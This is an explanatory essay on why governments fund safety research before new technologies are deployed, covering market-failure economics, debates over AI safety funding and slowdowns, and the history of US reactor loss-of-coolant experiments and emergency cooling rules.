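# Public funding of safety research for technologies not yet safe to deploy

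## Why governments might pay for safety research before a technology is used

Public safety research on a new technology is government-funded work to learn how the technology can cause harm, or to prevent that harm, before people use it outside the laboratory or test site. Governments have funded such work for nuclear reactors, parts of aviation, recombinant DNA (genetic material spliced together from different organisms), nanomaterials (substances engineered at the scale of billionths of a metre) and solar geoengineering (proposals to cool the Earth by reflecting some sunlight away). Several now fund it for artificial intelligence (AI).

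Safety research is easy to confuse with related activities. For batteries, it means studying why cells catch fire, how the fire spreads from one cell to the next, and what would stop it. A rule that a battery pack must survive a puncture is regulation. Puncturing the pack that a manufacturer wants to sell next year is product testing. A grant to make the pack hold more charge supports the technology itself. The findings of safety research may later shape the rule, the test and the product.

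In practice, safety research can be hard to separate from research that improves a product's performance. A material that stops a battery cell from catching fire may also let it charge faster, so a ministry that wants to help its battery industry has an incentive to classify the work as safety research.

### Why firms spend too little

Most of the economic case goes back to two economists who worked with the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, around 1960. In "The Simple Economics of Basic Scientific Research" (1959), Richard Nelson argued that private firms do less basic research than society would want because a firm pays for a project only if it expects to earn back more than the project costs. Basic research often produces results late, and they tend to be useful somewhere else, such as in a product line the firm does not have or in another laboratory's next experiment, so the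 firm that paid for the research collects only a fraction of the benefit.

Kenneth Arrow gave the argument its general form in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (1962). Research produces information, which is hard to sell. Any number of people can use it without using it up, so it does the most good when it is free, but then nobody earns anything by producing it. Buyers cannot judge what a finding is worth without learning it, and once they have learned it they no longer need to pay. Even a failed sale reveals something, as the National Academies' *Funding a Revolution* (1999) points out, because the would-be buyer now knows roughly what the discovery is and that a reputable seller thought it worth offering. Patents solve only part of the problem. In Arrow's hypothetical example, elaborate tests show that a metal resists high heat. Every user of the metal benefits,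 as does the next inventor who studies related metals, but no workable patent law could enable the tester to charge them all. Research is also risky, and firms cannot insure themselves against finding nothing. Arrow therefore expected private firms to invest too little in research, especially the most basic work, and concluded that government or some other body not governed by profit and loss would have to pay for it. He noted that people had long accepted a role for the state in some applied fields, including aeronautics.

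Economists call something a public good if one person can use it without leaving less for others and it is hard to exclude people who did not pay. Knowledge about hazards fits that description fairly well. If one shipyard pays to find out why a certain steel cracks in cold water, its rivals can stop buying the steel as soon as they learn the result. Keeping the result secret does not help much, since anyone can see which steel the shipyard has stopped using.

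When a reactor leaks, its owners lose equipment and sales, but the leak also harms people in its path, most of whom own no shares in the company and had no say in how it spent its research budget. This harm is an externality, and a firm that considers only its own finances will ignore it when deciding how much to spend on safety research.

An example with invented figures separates the two problems. Suppose a method for preventing one kind of accident costs $60 million to develop. Five firms make the technology, and the method would save each of them $20 million in repairs and lost output. It would save the public another $200 million in injuries and damage. The total benefit is (5 × $20 million) + $200 million = $300 million, five times the cost.

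| Who pays (figures in $ million) | Cost to each payer | Net gain to each firm that pays | Net gain to each firm that does not |
|---|---|---|---|
| One firm | 60 | −40 | 20 |
| Four firms | 15 | 5 | 20 |
| All five firms | 12 | 8 | – |
| The state | 60 | – | 20 |

No firm will pay $60 million alone for a method that saves it $20 million. If all five firms split the cost, each would come out $8 million ahead, but each would rather stay out and gain the full $20 million. While they all hold out for that, nobody develops the method. A binding contract could fix this. If the method cost $150 million, however, no contract among the firms would make sense, because together they would save only $100 million. The method would still be worth twice its cost, but the rest of the benefit would go to the public, so the state is the obvious body to cover the shortfall.

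### What firms do pay for, and what they leave

Companies also spend their own money on safety, for reasons that the simple model leaves out. The most direct is liability law, which turns the public's losses into the firm's losses. If courts made the five firms in the example pay for the full $200 million of public harm in equal shares, the method would save each firm 20 + 40 = $60 million. Since the method costs $60 million, a single firm would break even by developing it alone.

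Liability makes a firm bear the full cost of an accident only if every victim can trace the harm to its source, sue and win, and if the firm can pay. A company can lose no more than it owns, so an accident that does ten times that much damage costs it no more than one that bankrupts it. Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, notes in *AI Policy Considerations for the Trump Administration* that nobody would be left to bear the costs of an accident that caused human extinction.

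Reputation and the need to win customers also give manufacturers a reason to study the faults that buyers would notice. An airline will not buy an aircraft that it expects to crash, and a business will not hand its accounts to software that invents numbers. Firms also pay for some basic research. Nelson observed in 1959 that companies with many different products are the most likely to do so, because an unexpected finding is more likely to apply to something they sell. AcaWiki's *Why do firms do basic research (with their own money)?* summarises other motives that the economist Nathan Rosenberg later added. A firm may have to take part in a research community to follow its work, and where the government is the only buyer, good science can signal competence.

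Some critics reject the whole case for public science. A 2020 policy brief from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, traces that case to Francis Bacon, who held in 1605 that no individual could capture the full benefits of pure science. The brief objects that the evidence has never shown that government funding leads to science, then technology, then economic growth. This objection is weaker against safety research, which aims to avoid harm. A programme that prevented one serious accident could repay its cost without adding to growth. A separate dispute is whether public money displaces private spending. The biochemist Terence Kealey argues that it does, while *A Science Funding Contrarian*, in Issues in Science and Technology, cites farming and medicine in reply.

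Even if liability, reputation and customer demand work as well as one can reasonably hope, they leave fairly predictable gaps in the safety research that firms do. Firms have little reason to study hazards shared by a whole class of technology rather than specific to one company's product, or accidents so rare and large that no firm could pay for the damage. Harm that appears slowly, or among people who never bought the product, will not reduce sales. Measurement methods that outsiders could use to check a company's claims are worth more to the outsiders than to the company. Hardly any firm will willingly fund a study that might show that its main product should not go ahead.

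In *Reflections on "The Simple Economics of Basic Scientific Research"* (2006), Nelson stood by most of the original paper, including the view that universities and public laboratories are generally better places for basic research than company laboratories because they are much more used to making findings fully public. But Nelson had grown dissatisfied with explaining public research purely as a remedy for market failure. Nelson argued that saying markets do something badly is at best an incomplete account of why universities do it, or of whether they do it well. Similarly, the example of the five firms shows that private firms will underspend, but not whether a ministry would have picked the right method.

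### Acting early

The case for paying for safety research before a technology is used rests on timing. Research takes years, and its results are most useful while designs can still change. A young technology is easy to change, but nobody knows enough about its effects to say what to change. By the time the effects are clear, factories, suppliers, jobs and habits depend on it, and change is slow and expensive. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described this problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), and it is now called Collingridge's dilemma. Safety research is one of the few things that eases the dilemma, because it provides some of that knowledge while the technology is still easy to change.

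*Technology Speed Limits* (2026) gives this a precise form in an economic model. A technology is in either a bad state or a good one, and work on safeguards can move it from bad to good at a rate λ(*l*, *t*), where *l* is the scale of use and *t* is time. The model assumes that this rate falls, or at best stays level, as *l* grows, because harms at large scale are harder to mitigate. If the rate falls, a year of safety work achieves more while use is small than it would after use has grown. The model does not test Collingridge's claim, but it shows what must be true for the argument for acting early to hold.

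A serious argument against early funding is that it is hard to study the hazards of something that does not yet exist. Nelson's later essay, which is about discovery in general, gives a relevant example. William Shockley's team at Bell Laboratories built a semiconductor device that amplified as intended, but not in the way they had predicted. Shockley went back to the physics to explain the difference, and this work eventually led to a Nobel Prize. Nelson concludes that practice often comes before understanding. If experts can misjudge why their own working device works, they can certainly misjudge how an unbuilt one will fail, and a government that funds safety research too early may pay to study the dangers of a design that nobody ends up using.

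Arrow noted in his paper that at the start of an inquiry, all lines of work seem nearly equally likely to succeed, which is a reason to begin with a wide variety of studies and drop the less promising ones as results come in. For safety research, this suggests funding many cheap projects in the early years and large experiments only once there is a prototype. Most technologies go through a period when a working version exists but few people depend on it. A programme that already has trained people and some instruments can make use of that period, while one that starts from nothing after the first accident has probably missed it.

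### Changing the order in which technologies arrive

A broader form of the timing argument concerns the order in which technologies arrive. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom described differential technological development, the idea that if a dangerous technology is likely to arrive eventually, what arrives before it may still matter a great deal. Anders Sandberg, a researcher at Oxford, states the principle in *Differential Technology Development* as "Leverage risk-reducing interactions between technologies by affecting their relative timing." A government following it would speed up technologies that reduce a risk and, where it can, slow down those that increase it.

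In *Differential technology development*, Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues (2022) divide technologies that reduce risk into safety, defensive and substitute technologies. A safety technology modifies the risky one, as carbon capture does for a coal plant. A defensive technology limits the damage without changing the risky technology, as a vaccine would against an engineered virus. A substitute does the same job with less danger, as wind power does in place of coal. The approach depends on foreseeing a technology's effects and changing when it arrives, and Sandbrink and colleagues find that both are sometimes possible. Research funding agencies are well placed to apply it because they decide every year which work goes first.

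Speeding up safety research has a practical advantage over slowing down dangerous technology, because people find ways around bans. Sandberg reviews attempts to restrict technologies, from margarine to blinding laser weapons, and finds that none worked completely. Bans tend to work when the technology needs large, visible and expensive facilities, when few people want it, or when one authority decides. They tend to fail when people can develop the technology cheaply and in secret. Where a ban is likely to fail, having safeguards ready in time may be most of what a government can achieve.

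### Research instead of a slowdown, or during one

Both parts of that idea, speeding up safeguards and slowing down the hazard, now figure in the politics of AI, where three research fields come up often. Interpretability is the study of what happens inside an AI model and why it produces a given output. Developers train these models on data instead of writing their rules by hand, so even they cannot simply read off why a model produced a particular output. Alignment research tries to make AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend. AI control research looks for ways to keep a system's actions within bounds even if alignment has failed, for example by having other software check what it does or by limiting what it can access.

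Some people want safety research instead of a slowdown. In September 2026, several heads of AI companies were calling for the industry to slow its most advanced work, and US legislators had introduced a bill to pause it temporarily. Daniel Castro responded in the Center for Data Innovation's *The Case for Safer AI Without Slowing Progress*. An Anthropic researcher had put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10 percent, and Castro replied that nobody has an empirical basis for such a number. He argued that extinction would require a long chain of events, and that researchers have shown only parts of it in controlled settings. In his view, the uncertainty justifies research into tests for dangerous capabilities, better containment and monitoring, alignment, and interpretability. Castro added that more capable AI would give researchers better tools for this work, so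 slowing its development could also slow progress on safety.

Castro reasonably argues that uncertainty is a reason to investigate, but also claims that a slowdown is unnecessary. The lack of a good estimate does not establish this second claim, because a probability that nobody can calculate may still be high. The claim also depends on the research producing results before the systems it is meant to make safe are in wide use, and Castro gives no schedule for that.

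Others favor research spending because it is the politically feasible option. Philip Fox, of the KIRA Center in Berlin, states this reasoning in the title of *When AI Policy is Handcuffed, Spend on Alignment* (2025). In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock (2026) argue that governments should avoid heavy regulation for now while building the ability to regulate competently later. They also maintain that some policies reduce risk without meaningfully hindering innovation.

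Supporters of a slowdown want the extra time for safety research. *Technology Speed Limits* says that slower scaling gives time for AI safety research, among other things, and describes this view as quite widespread among the leading AI companies. On this reasoning, a pause is only as valuable as the research done during it. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) argues that if each year of alignment research achieves less than the last, another year of delay will eventually add more risk from other technologies that arrive in the meantime, such as self-replicating nanotechnology, than it removes from AI. The paper also expresses doubt that countries could coordinate well enough to delay every risky technology at once. Supporters and opponents of a slowdown can therefore vote for the same research budget, which may explain some of its appeal, while disagreeing about what should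 happen if the research runs late.

### Is AI safety a public good?

International statements now often call AI safety a public good. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, 2025), a paper by sixteen authors from universities and policy institutes, checks whether the term fits by applying the two standard conditions. One party's use of a public good must not leave less for others, and it must be impossible to keep anyone from using it. Ocean fish stocks are open to everyone but fail the first condition, because each catch leaves less for the next boat. An academic journal can serve any number of readers but fails the second, because its publisher can shut out those who do not subscribe. A stable climate meets both, since one country's benefit takes nothing from another's and no country can be excluded.

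Knowledge from AI safety research is often a public good. Intellectual property protection may restrict the use of a new interpretability technique for a time, but Blomquist and colleagues expect the technique to eventually influence practice across the field. Computing power, research money and skilled people are private goods, since a specialist who works for one laboratory, for example, is not available to another. Producing the public good therefore requires scarce private inputs, which is the situation Arrow described. The spread of knowledge also depends on open publication. AI researchers have historically shared their papers and code openly, but companies under competitive pressure can stop doing so. A public funder can at least make publication a condition of the grant.

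Countries can free-ride on one another just as firms can, and each may hesitate to pay for safety while a rival spends on military or economic advantage. The paper gives two reasons why safety research may still be funded. A large state may gain enough from a public good to supply it alone. Some technical advances are also "single best-shot" goods, where one success anywhere serves everybody, so it makes sense to concentrate resources. Formal verification, the mathematical proof that software behaves as specified, might be one. Putting safeguards into practice, however, depends on every country, because unsafe development in any one of them can endanger the rest, and research funding alone does not solve that.

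Blomquist and colleagues also see ways the label could do harm. If everyone is responsible, the few companies and states that build the most capable systems may feel less responsible. Companies might cut their own safety research if others expected them to pay for it and share the results. Much of the work is also hard to separate from making AI more capable. Blomquist and colleagues class incident-response plans, shutdown mechanisms and tools that detect harmful output as separable from capability research, but they consider alignment research and work on reliability closely tied to it. That overlap is awkward for a government because companies already have their own reasons to pay for research that improves their products, and because the government may not want to publish results that a rival state could use to build stronger systems.

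## Nuclear reactors: research on loss-of-coolant accidents

The United States began funding reactor safety experiments before it had any commercial nuclear plants. But utilities were running about 70 reactors by the time researchers used a working reactor to test the system meant to stop the worst accident those plants could have. The delay was due partly to engineering problems and partly to how the government had organised the work.

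Congress created the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), a federal agency, in 1946. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 opened nuclear power to private companies and gave the AEC three jobs: making weapons, promoting commercial reactors and protecting the public from them. In 1955, one commissioner, Willard Libby, worried that nuclear power would be "killed aborning by unnecessary regulation." According to Walker and Wellock (2010), in *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009*, the agency put weapons and promotion ahead of safety, which gradually damaged its credibility on safety. Both historians worked for the AEC's successor, so their account is not a hostile one.

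The AEC licensed plants in two steps. A utility could get a construction permit while safety questions about its design were still open, as long as the AEC had "reasonable assurance" that the plant could run without undue risk. It needed a second licence to load fuel and start up. Officials knew the policy was open to dispute, but they saw no other way to build an industry quickly. The arrangement depended on research settling the open safety questions while plants were being built.

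### Destroying reactors in Idaho

The AEC ran its more dangerous experiments at the National Reactor Testing Station, in the Idaho desert near the town of Arco. One of the first used BORAX-I, a small reactor that Argonne National Laboratory built there in 1953 to learn whether water could safely boil inside a reactor core. The engineers provoked a series of emergencies, and each time the reactor shut itself down, because boiling drove liquid water out of the core and the chain reaction could not continue without that water to slow the neutrons. The engineers then wanted to find the limits of this effect.

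Walter Zinn, Argonne's director, asked AEC headquarters for permission to destroy the reactor. According to the Idaho National Laboratory (2024), Zinn wrote that at worst the site would be out of use "for some weeks" during decontamination, and argued that nuclear hazards would remain a matter of speculation until scientists began measuring the effects of accidents. On 21 July 1954 the meteorologist called off the test because of the wind direction. The next day the crew forced a control rod out of the core, which destroyed the reactor.

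The BORAX tests convinced the AEC that it could learn from deliberately causing accidents under controlled conditions. In 1955 it began the Special Power Excursion Reactor Tests, or SPERT. An excursion is an unplanned surge in the rate of fission. The American Nuclear Society describes SPERT-I as little more than a core in a tank, with no cooling system and no equipment for producing power. Its operators subjected it to increasingly violent surges until they destroyed it. The tests showed that several natural mechanisms limit an excursion. The government presented much of this work at international conferences in Geneva, and physicists advising utilities read the reports when deciding which type of reactor to recommend, according to the Idaho National Laboratory. A single company would have had little reason to pay for knowledge that was shared this freely.

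SPERT dealt with reactors that produce too much power, but by the early 1960s safety specialists were more worried about a reactor that had shut down but had lost its cooling water. The SPERT results offered little guidance on that problem.

### What happens when a reactor loses its water

The core of a large water-cooled reactor holds about a hundred tons of uranium, as ceramic pellets stacked inside tens of thousands of thin zirconium-alloy tubes called cladding. At full power the centres of the pellets reach about 4,000°F, while water flowing past the tubes keeps the cladding near 600°F.

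If the largest pipe carrying water to the core snaps in two, the high-pressure water flashes to steam and rushes out of the break, a phase that engineers call blowdown. The chain reaction stops, but radioactive material in the fuel goes on decaying and at first gives off heat at about 7 percent of the reactor's former output. A plant that generates 1,000 megawatts of electricity produces roughly 3,000 megawatts of heat, so about 210 megawatts remain, with nothing to carry them away.

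The cladding then heats up within seconds. It can swell and burst, narrowing the channels that new water would have to flow through. As it gets hotter, its zirconium reacts with steam. The reaction releases more heat, produces hydrogen that can burn or explode, and leaves the metal so brittle that cold water can shatter it. If enough cladding tubes break, the core slumps into a heap that water can no longer penetrate, and the fuel melts. In the worst case, the molten fuel burns through the steel reactor vessel and then through the concrete floor of the containment building, the sealed structure around the reactor.

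To interrupt this sequence, an emergency core cooling system must get water to the fuel within about a minute, while the tubes are still in their rows, and keep the fuel covered for as long as the decay heat lasts. Some designs flood the core from below, and others spray it from above.

Regulators at first treated emergency cooling as one safeguard among several because they trusted the containment building to contain any accident. That trust weakened as reactors grew larger and produced more decay heat, since manufacturers had not enlarged the containment buildings to match. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a panel of outside experts, pressed the AEC on the problem in 1966, and the AEC set up a task force under William Ergen of Oak Ridge National Laboratory. Half of its twelve members came from industry. In its 1967 report, the task force expressed confidence in existing cooling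 systems but conceded that if they failed, the containment might fail too. The AEC published the report with a press release that disclosed none of its substance. Protection against a catastrophe now depended on cooling systems that nobody had tested in a real accident or a realistic simulation.

### LOFT falls behind

The AEC had planned such an imitation since 1963. The Loss-of-Fluid Test reactor, or LOFT, was to be a small but complete pressurised-water reactor (the most common commercial type, in which high pressure keeps the water from boiling) producing 50 megawatts of heat. The AEC originally intended to cut off its coolant, let the core melt and measure what escaped. Early in 1967, because larger reactors now depended so heavily on emergency cooling, it changed the purpose to testing whether that cooling would prevent the melting. The schedule slipped, as Walker (1992) describes in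 *Containing the Atom*, a detailed history of regulation in those years.

| When the AEC or its contractor made the estimate | Expected date of the main nuclear test |
|---|---|
| January 1964 | Winter of 1968 |
| July 1965 | April 1969 |
| 1967 | May to December 1971 |
| Early 1970 | Late 1974 |
| *Actual date of the first nuclear test* | *9 December 1978* |

Utilities ordered reactors without waiting for this research. In 1967 alone they ordered 31, which made up nearly half of all the generating capacity they bought that year. Reactors were also getting bigger. A 515-megawatt plant was considered large in 1963, but between 1963 and 1969 the AEC issued construction permits for 38 larger ones, most of them between 800 and 1,100 megawatts. The AEC's regulatory staff grew by about half between 1965 and 1970, while its caseload grew about sevenfold.

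Several problems delayed LOFT. Phillips Petroleum, which ran the project for the AEC, managed it badly and failed to hire the engineers it needed. The 1967 change of purpose required a new design, which virtually stopped construction for two years. Milton Shaw, who headed the AEC's reactor development division, then insisted on building the test reactor to strict quality standards. Phillips objected that this made little sense for a reactor built to undergo an accident. Shaw replied, reasonably, that a faulty weld could spoil an experiment, but the policy added delay and expense.

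Federal budgets were also tightening because of the Vietnam War and new social programmes. The Bureau of the Budget asked why the AEC needed more money for safety research when it was licensing reactors it had judged safe. Any agency that both approves a technology and studies its dangers will face a similar question. The AEC replied, accurately, that a construction permit was not an operating licence and that many issues remained open, but this answer would have alarmed people living near plants under construction.

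Shaw also had to fund safety research for the breeder reactor, which the AEC's leaders and their overseers in Congress wanted. A breeder turns common uranium into plutonium and so makes more fuel than it uses. Annual spending on water-reactor safety research fell from more than $30 million in the mid-1960s to about $23 million between 1968 and 1971, while breeder safety research reached $7 million in fiscal 1970. Critics later charged that the AEC had sacrificed the safety of reactors people already lived near for one that did not yet exist. The figures support much of this charge, but they do not show that the breeder delayed LOFT, whose own budget rose gradually through these years. Walker doubts that tight budgets were the main cause of LOFT's delay, but finds that they forced the AEC to suspend or end other tests and lay off researchers.

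The companies that sold reactors declined to make up the funding shortfall. They already paid for work on their own safety systems and believed their designs had more than enough safety margin. They complained that LOFT was "soaking up money and manpower" and would produce results too late to be useful. After one meeting, a member of the advisory committee's staff noted that the companies seemed to think the AEC should pay to answer the safety questions because it had raised them.

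### A nine-inch core

While LOFT was under construction, researchers in Idaho ran preliminary experiments on a much smaller rig called semiscale. Its core was nine inches long, compared with twelve feet in a power reactor, and used electric heaters instead of uranium to simulate decay heat. In late 1970 and early 1971, the researchers heated the core, opened a break in the piping to let the water escape, and injected emergency coolant.

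The emergency coolant did not reach the core. Steam pressure from the blowdown blocked its path, and about 90 percent of the coolant flowed out of the break that had drained the system. The contractor reported "little or no cooling by the emergency coolant."

A rig that small could not show that a commercial plant would behave the same way. It had one loop of piping to carry water to and from the core, whereas a commercial plant had two to four, so water blocked on one route might get in by another. Its proportions were also wrong. In a narrow vessel, for example, more of the water touches hot metal and boils before reaching the core. But the AEC had never tested emergency cooling in a large plant, so its case for safety depended on computer programs, and those programs had not predicted the Idaho results. Their failure on a simple rig was a reason to trust them less on a complicated reactor.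 One of the scientists involved was fairly sure that emergency water would flood a real core but admitted that "we can't quantify the margin of safety we have."

Manufacturers had said that hot cladding would swell by no more than 60 percent, but researchers at Oak Ridge found that it could swell by more than 100 percent. Manufacturers had also said that cladding would survive up to 2,700°F, but in the Oak Ridge tests it became significantly brittle after two minutes at 2,500°F, or after 35 minutes at 1,950°F.

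The AEC tried to keep the semiscale results quiet, even from the congressional committee that oversaw it. Stephen Hanauer, who led an internal review, learned that eight of the twelve people doing supporting work for LOFT in Idaho were about to lose their jobs, and that technicians had taken the semiscale rig apart to build a better one but had no money to put it back together. The *Washington Post* broke the story on 26 May 1971. Glenn Seaborg, the AEC's chairman, asked the budget office for emergency funds and got $2 million. A senior colleague, who had told Congress that if the test results had looked better, "we might not have been allowed to come up here asking for money," thought the agency needed another $30 million or $40 million.

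In June 1971, before Hanauer's group had finished, the AEC issued interim rules. A plant's owner had to calculate that in a loss-of-coolant accident the cladding would stay below 2,300°F, and had to assume that all the emergency water injected during blowdown was lost. To comply, a few plants would have to reduce power, by an estimated 7 or 8 percent at two reactors in Florida. The AEC could have required such reductions all along, to make plants safer at a fairly small loss of output while the research was incomplete.

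### The hearings of 1972 and 1973

The interim rules did not settle the argument. The Union of Concerned Scientists, formed at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in 1969, had stumbled on the issue while opposing a licence for the Pilgrim plant near Boston. *Challenging the Atomic Energy Commission on Nuclear Reactor Safety*, a chapter written during the dispute, describes how little the group's members knew at first. Daniel Ford was a young economist, and the physicist Henry Kendall later admitted he had been unsure of the basic differences between the two main kinds of water-cooled reactor. But they understood the physics in the AEC's calculations, and they needed to find only one weak point.

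The group thought it had found several problems. The interim rules assumed that the core would keep its shape during an accident, but in the Oak Ridge tests fuel rods had buckled and burst hundreds of degrees below the permitted temperature. The computer programs relied on simplified descriptions of a violent process that nobody had observed at full scale. The group extrapolated a 1957 AEC study to modern reactors and calculated that a large release could kill people 75 miles downwind in certain weather. It called for a halt to new operating licences.

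The AEC cancelled funding for the Oak Ridge fuel experiments in June 1971, soon after they began to produce awkward results. William Cottrell, who directed nuclear safety research at Oak Ridge, wrote back in protest that "No one really knows what will happen in a reactor core" after a loss of coolant. In December 1971 a licensing board declined to approve the Indian Point II plant in New York because it had too little information about emergency cooling. The AEC decided to hold one national hearing on the issue instead of arguing it separately for each plant.

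The hearing began in January 1972 and took 135 days over a year and a half, producing a transcript of more than 22,000 pages. It harmed the AEC most by showing that some of the government's own experts doubted the agency's rules. Ford testified in August 1972 that the group had started work not knowing that anyone inside the nuclear establishment shared its views, and had been astonished by how many people at Oak Ridge and the Idaho station did. These scientists generally avoided the group's more alarming language. They complained that the AEC claimed to know more than its experiments had established, a criticism that was harder for the agency to dismiss.

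The AEC replied that its critics were asking for certainty, while the law required only reasonable assurance. It pointed out that its rules were based on worst-case assumptions at nearly every step, that the semiscale rig was a poor model of a power plant, and that other experiments on emergency cooling had matched predictions. In a separate case, the consumer advocate Ralph Nader and others asked it to shut down or reduce the power of twenty reactors. The AEC refused, calling the loss-of-coolant accident "perhaps the most-studied hypothetical accident in history". A federal appeals court upheld the refusal in *Nader v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1975). The court reasoned that if the agency had to close plants whenever a witness criticised their safety, it could never investigate whether stricter standards were needed. This is a fair point about incentives, but it is also a good reason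 to finish the investigation before so many plants are operating.

### How the AEC chose 2,200°F and 17 percent

The AEC's final rule, announced in December 1973, limited cladding temperature to 2,200°F and oxidation to 17 percent of the cladding's thickness at any point. In *The History of LOCA Embrittlement Criteria*, Hache and Chung (2001) used the hearing record to trace both limits mainly to simple tests by Hobson, a researcher at Oak Ridge.

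Zirconium cladding in hot steam forms a layer of oxide over a layer of oxygen-rich metal. Both layers are brittle, so the tube's strength depends on the ordinary metal that remains beneath them. Hobson heated lengths of cladding in steam, plunged them into water, cut them into rings, and squeezed the rings slowly or struck them. Hobson then fitted the broken pieces back together and judged from their shape whether the metal had bent at all before it broke.

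When Hobson squeezed the rings slowly at about 275°F, roughly the temperature of the water during reflooding, they lost all their ductility once the two brittle layers together made up about 44 percent of the wall's original thickness. The AEC's staff first proposed that share as the limit. It then switched to a limit of 17 percent on the share of the wall that a standard formula, the Baker-Just equation, predicts will react with steam. When the staff plotted the two measures together, the 17 percent line fell below the 44 percent line, so the new limit was slightly stricter. At a steady temperature, this kind of oxidation grows with the square root of time, so cladding that takes 5 minutes to reach 8.5 percent takes 20 minutes to reach 17. Hobson's threshold held only for cladding oxidised below 2,200°F, which is why the AEC set its temperature limit there.

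The commissioners could have set looser limits, since in other experiments hot cladding had survived a sudden drenching even when it was badly oxidised. They found those results reassuring but did not base the rule on them, because that would have meant assuming they knew in detail what forces act on a fuel rod during an accident. Instead, they required that the metal still be able to bend. Later research mostly supported their decision. In the early 1980s Japanese researchers clamped the ends of tubes, as the surrounding structure might grip them in a real core, and then drenched them. The clamped tubes failed much sooner than free ones, and the 17 percent limit was adequate for them only by a small margin.

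The hearing produced a stricter rule, based on a public experiment and an open acknowledgment of what was unknown, but the computer programs remained unreliable. An assessment that the Federation of American Scientists (1975) quoted found that no existing program could adequately describe how water and steam would flow in a damaged reactor. It also reported that many reactor designers, perhaps most, thought the new rule too conservative. Only larger experiments could settle whether they were right.

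### A regulator with its own research budget

By then Congress was ready to break up the AEC. Critics had long objected that the agency both developed reactors and regulated them, and the fight over emergency cooling had given them ample evidence. The industry also had complaints, mainly about slow licensing. After the Arab oil embargo of 1973, President Nixon asked for an agency that could concentrate on licensing and presumably speed it up. The Energy Reorganization Act of 1974 therefore had supporters with opposite aims. The act gave reactor development to a new Energy Research and Development Administration, which later became part of the Department of Energy, and regulation to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which opened in January 1975.

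The Act also gave the NRC an Office of Nuclear Regulatory Research. The history of the AEC suggests why a regulator would want one. In the 1960s the licensing staff had to ask Shaw's division for the experiments it needed, and Shaw's division was busy building reactors. It ignored requests to study designs that could survive a meltdown, and did not always tell the licensing staff what projects cost or when they would finish. Under the new law the NRC could choose its own research and pay for it, and other federal agencies had to supply their laboratories in return for payment. The NRC did not need to own a test reactor to direct one. LOFT stayed with the energy agency, and a contractor operated it on the NRC's behalf. (Whether a government needs laboratories of its own is also in dispute in proposals for AI.)

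The NRC called much of this work confirmatory research, meaning research that gives the regulator an independent way to check a company's safety evidence. A company that wants a licence must supply that evidence itself, including any tests its design requires. For emergency cooling, the NRC maintained two kinds of computer program. One used the pessimistic assumptions of the 1973 rule, and the staff relied on it in licensing. The other was designed to predict what would actually happen in an accident. With only the first kind, a regulator can tell whether a company has followed the rules but not how much margin the rules provide.

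The industry organised its own research through the Electric Power Research Institute, which utilities founded in 1972 to pool their money. The institute worked on problems its members had in common and developed computer programs for them to use. Industry and government research overlapped. Analysts used one of the institute's programs to predict the result of a LOFT experiment and compared the prediction with the data. *Considerations for Realistic ECCS Evaluation Methodology for LWRs*, by Rohatgi and Saha of the government's Brookhaven laboratory and Chexal of the institute, reviewed the formulas that such programs should contain. Sharing data this way saves money, and a regulator can accept it as long as its staff can reach their own conclusions from the results.

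The confirmatory role directs the regulator's research towards designs companies have already chosen, and so tends to leave research on better designs to others.

### LOFT's results

LOFT ran its first nuclear loss-of-coolant experiment on 9 December 1978, fifteen years after the AEC planned it. The operators simulated a complete break in one of the large pipes that bring water to the core. Time reported that two valves snapped open, the coolant rushed out, and a backup system failed as planned. Emergency water began to flow in after 17 seconds. The core temperature peaked at 960°F (516°C), less than half the limit of 2,200°F, then fell to 300°F (149°C). An NRC official declared the test a success.

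Kendall called the first LOFT experiment meaningless because the reactor had less than 2 percent of the output of a typical plant. That was too harsh, since LOFT had real nuclear fuel, a complete set of safety systems and volumes scaled from those of commercial reactors, which made it a much better test of the computer programs than semiscale had been. A second experiment ran the fuel about 50 percent harder, and *LOFT results demonstrate resistance of unpressurized PWR fuel to loss-of-coolant accidents* reported that the fuel was still fit to use after both. But Kendall was right that a small reactor could not settle how steam and water move through a large one. That took a joint programme in which Germany and Japan built large test facilities without nuclear fuel, and the United States supplied advanced instruments and a computer program. All three countries shared the results, according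 to GRS, Germany's reactor safety research organisation. The German facility reproduced parts of a reactor vessel at full size, so researchers could study directly whether emergency water would bypass the core.

On 28 March 1979, less than four months after LOFT's first nuclear test, a relief valve stuck open at a commercial reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, and its cooling water slowly drained away. The emergency cooling started as designed, but the operators misread their instruments and reduced it to a trickle. About half the core melted. The containment held, and less than 20 curies of radioactive iodine escaped, out of 66 million in the reactor. For more than a decade, researchers and regulators had concentrated on the sudden break of a large pipe, on the theory that a system able to handle the worst case could handle anything smaller. The equipment largely bore out that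 theory, but the research had hardly examined the danger of operator error.

LOFT was useful here too, because a working test reactor can be used to study new questions. Its operators simulated the Three Mile Island accident, then other small leaks and equipment failures. When the United States prepared to close the reactor, other countries helped pay for further experiments. In the last one, in July 1985, the operators deliberately melted a bundle of fuel, which was close to what the AEC had planned in 1963. By then they had run 38 accident scenarios with nuclear fuel, according to the Idaho National Laboratory's *Loss of Fluid Test Facility*.

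### The 1988 rule

The 1973 rule specified how companies had to do their calculations as well as the limits they had to meet. For example, they had to add 20 percent to the standard estimate of decay heat and treat the emergency water injected during blowdown as lost. These assumptions made up for gaps in knowledge at the time. By the late 1980s, LOFT, semiscale and the foreign facilities had produced about two decades of data, which the NRC gathered in its *Compendium of ECCS research for realistic LOCA analysis*.

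In 1988 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) changed the rule. A company could still use the old method, or it could calculate what would most likely happen in an accident, estimate how wrong that calculation might be, and show with high probability that the plant would stay within the limits. The NRC's *Best-Estimate Calculations of Emergency Core Cooling System Performance* (1989) treated 95 percent as high enough. In an example with invented results, the old method gives a peak temperature of 2,190°F, so the plant meets the 2,200°F limit but has no room to raise its power. A realistic calculation might give 1,600°F, with a 95 percent chance that the true figure is below 1,900°F. That leaves a demonstrated margin of 300 degrees, and the owner can use some of it to raise the plant's power and sell more electricity.

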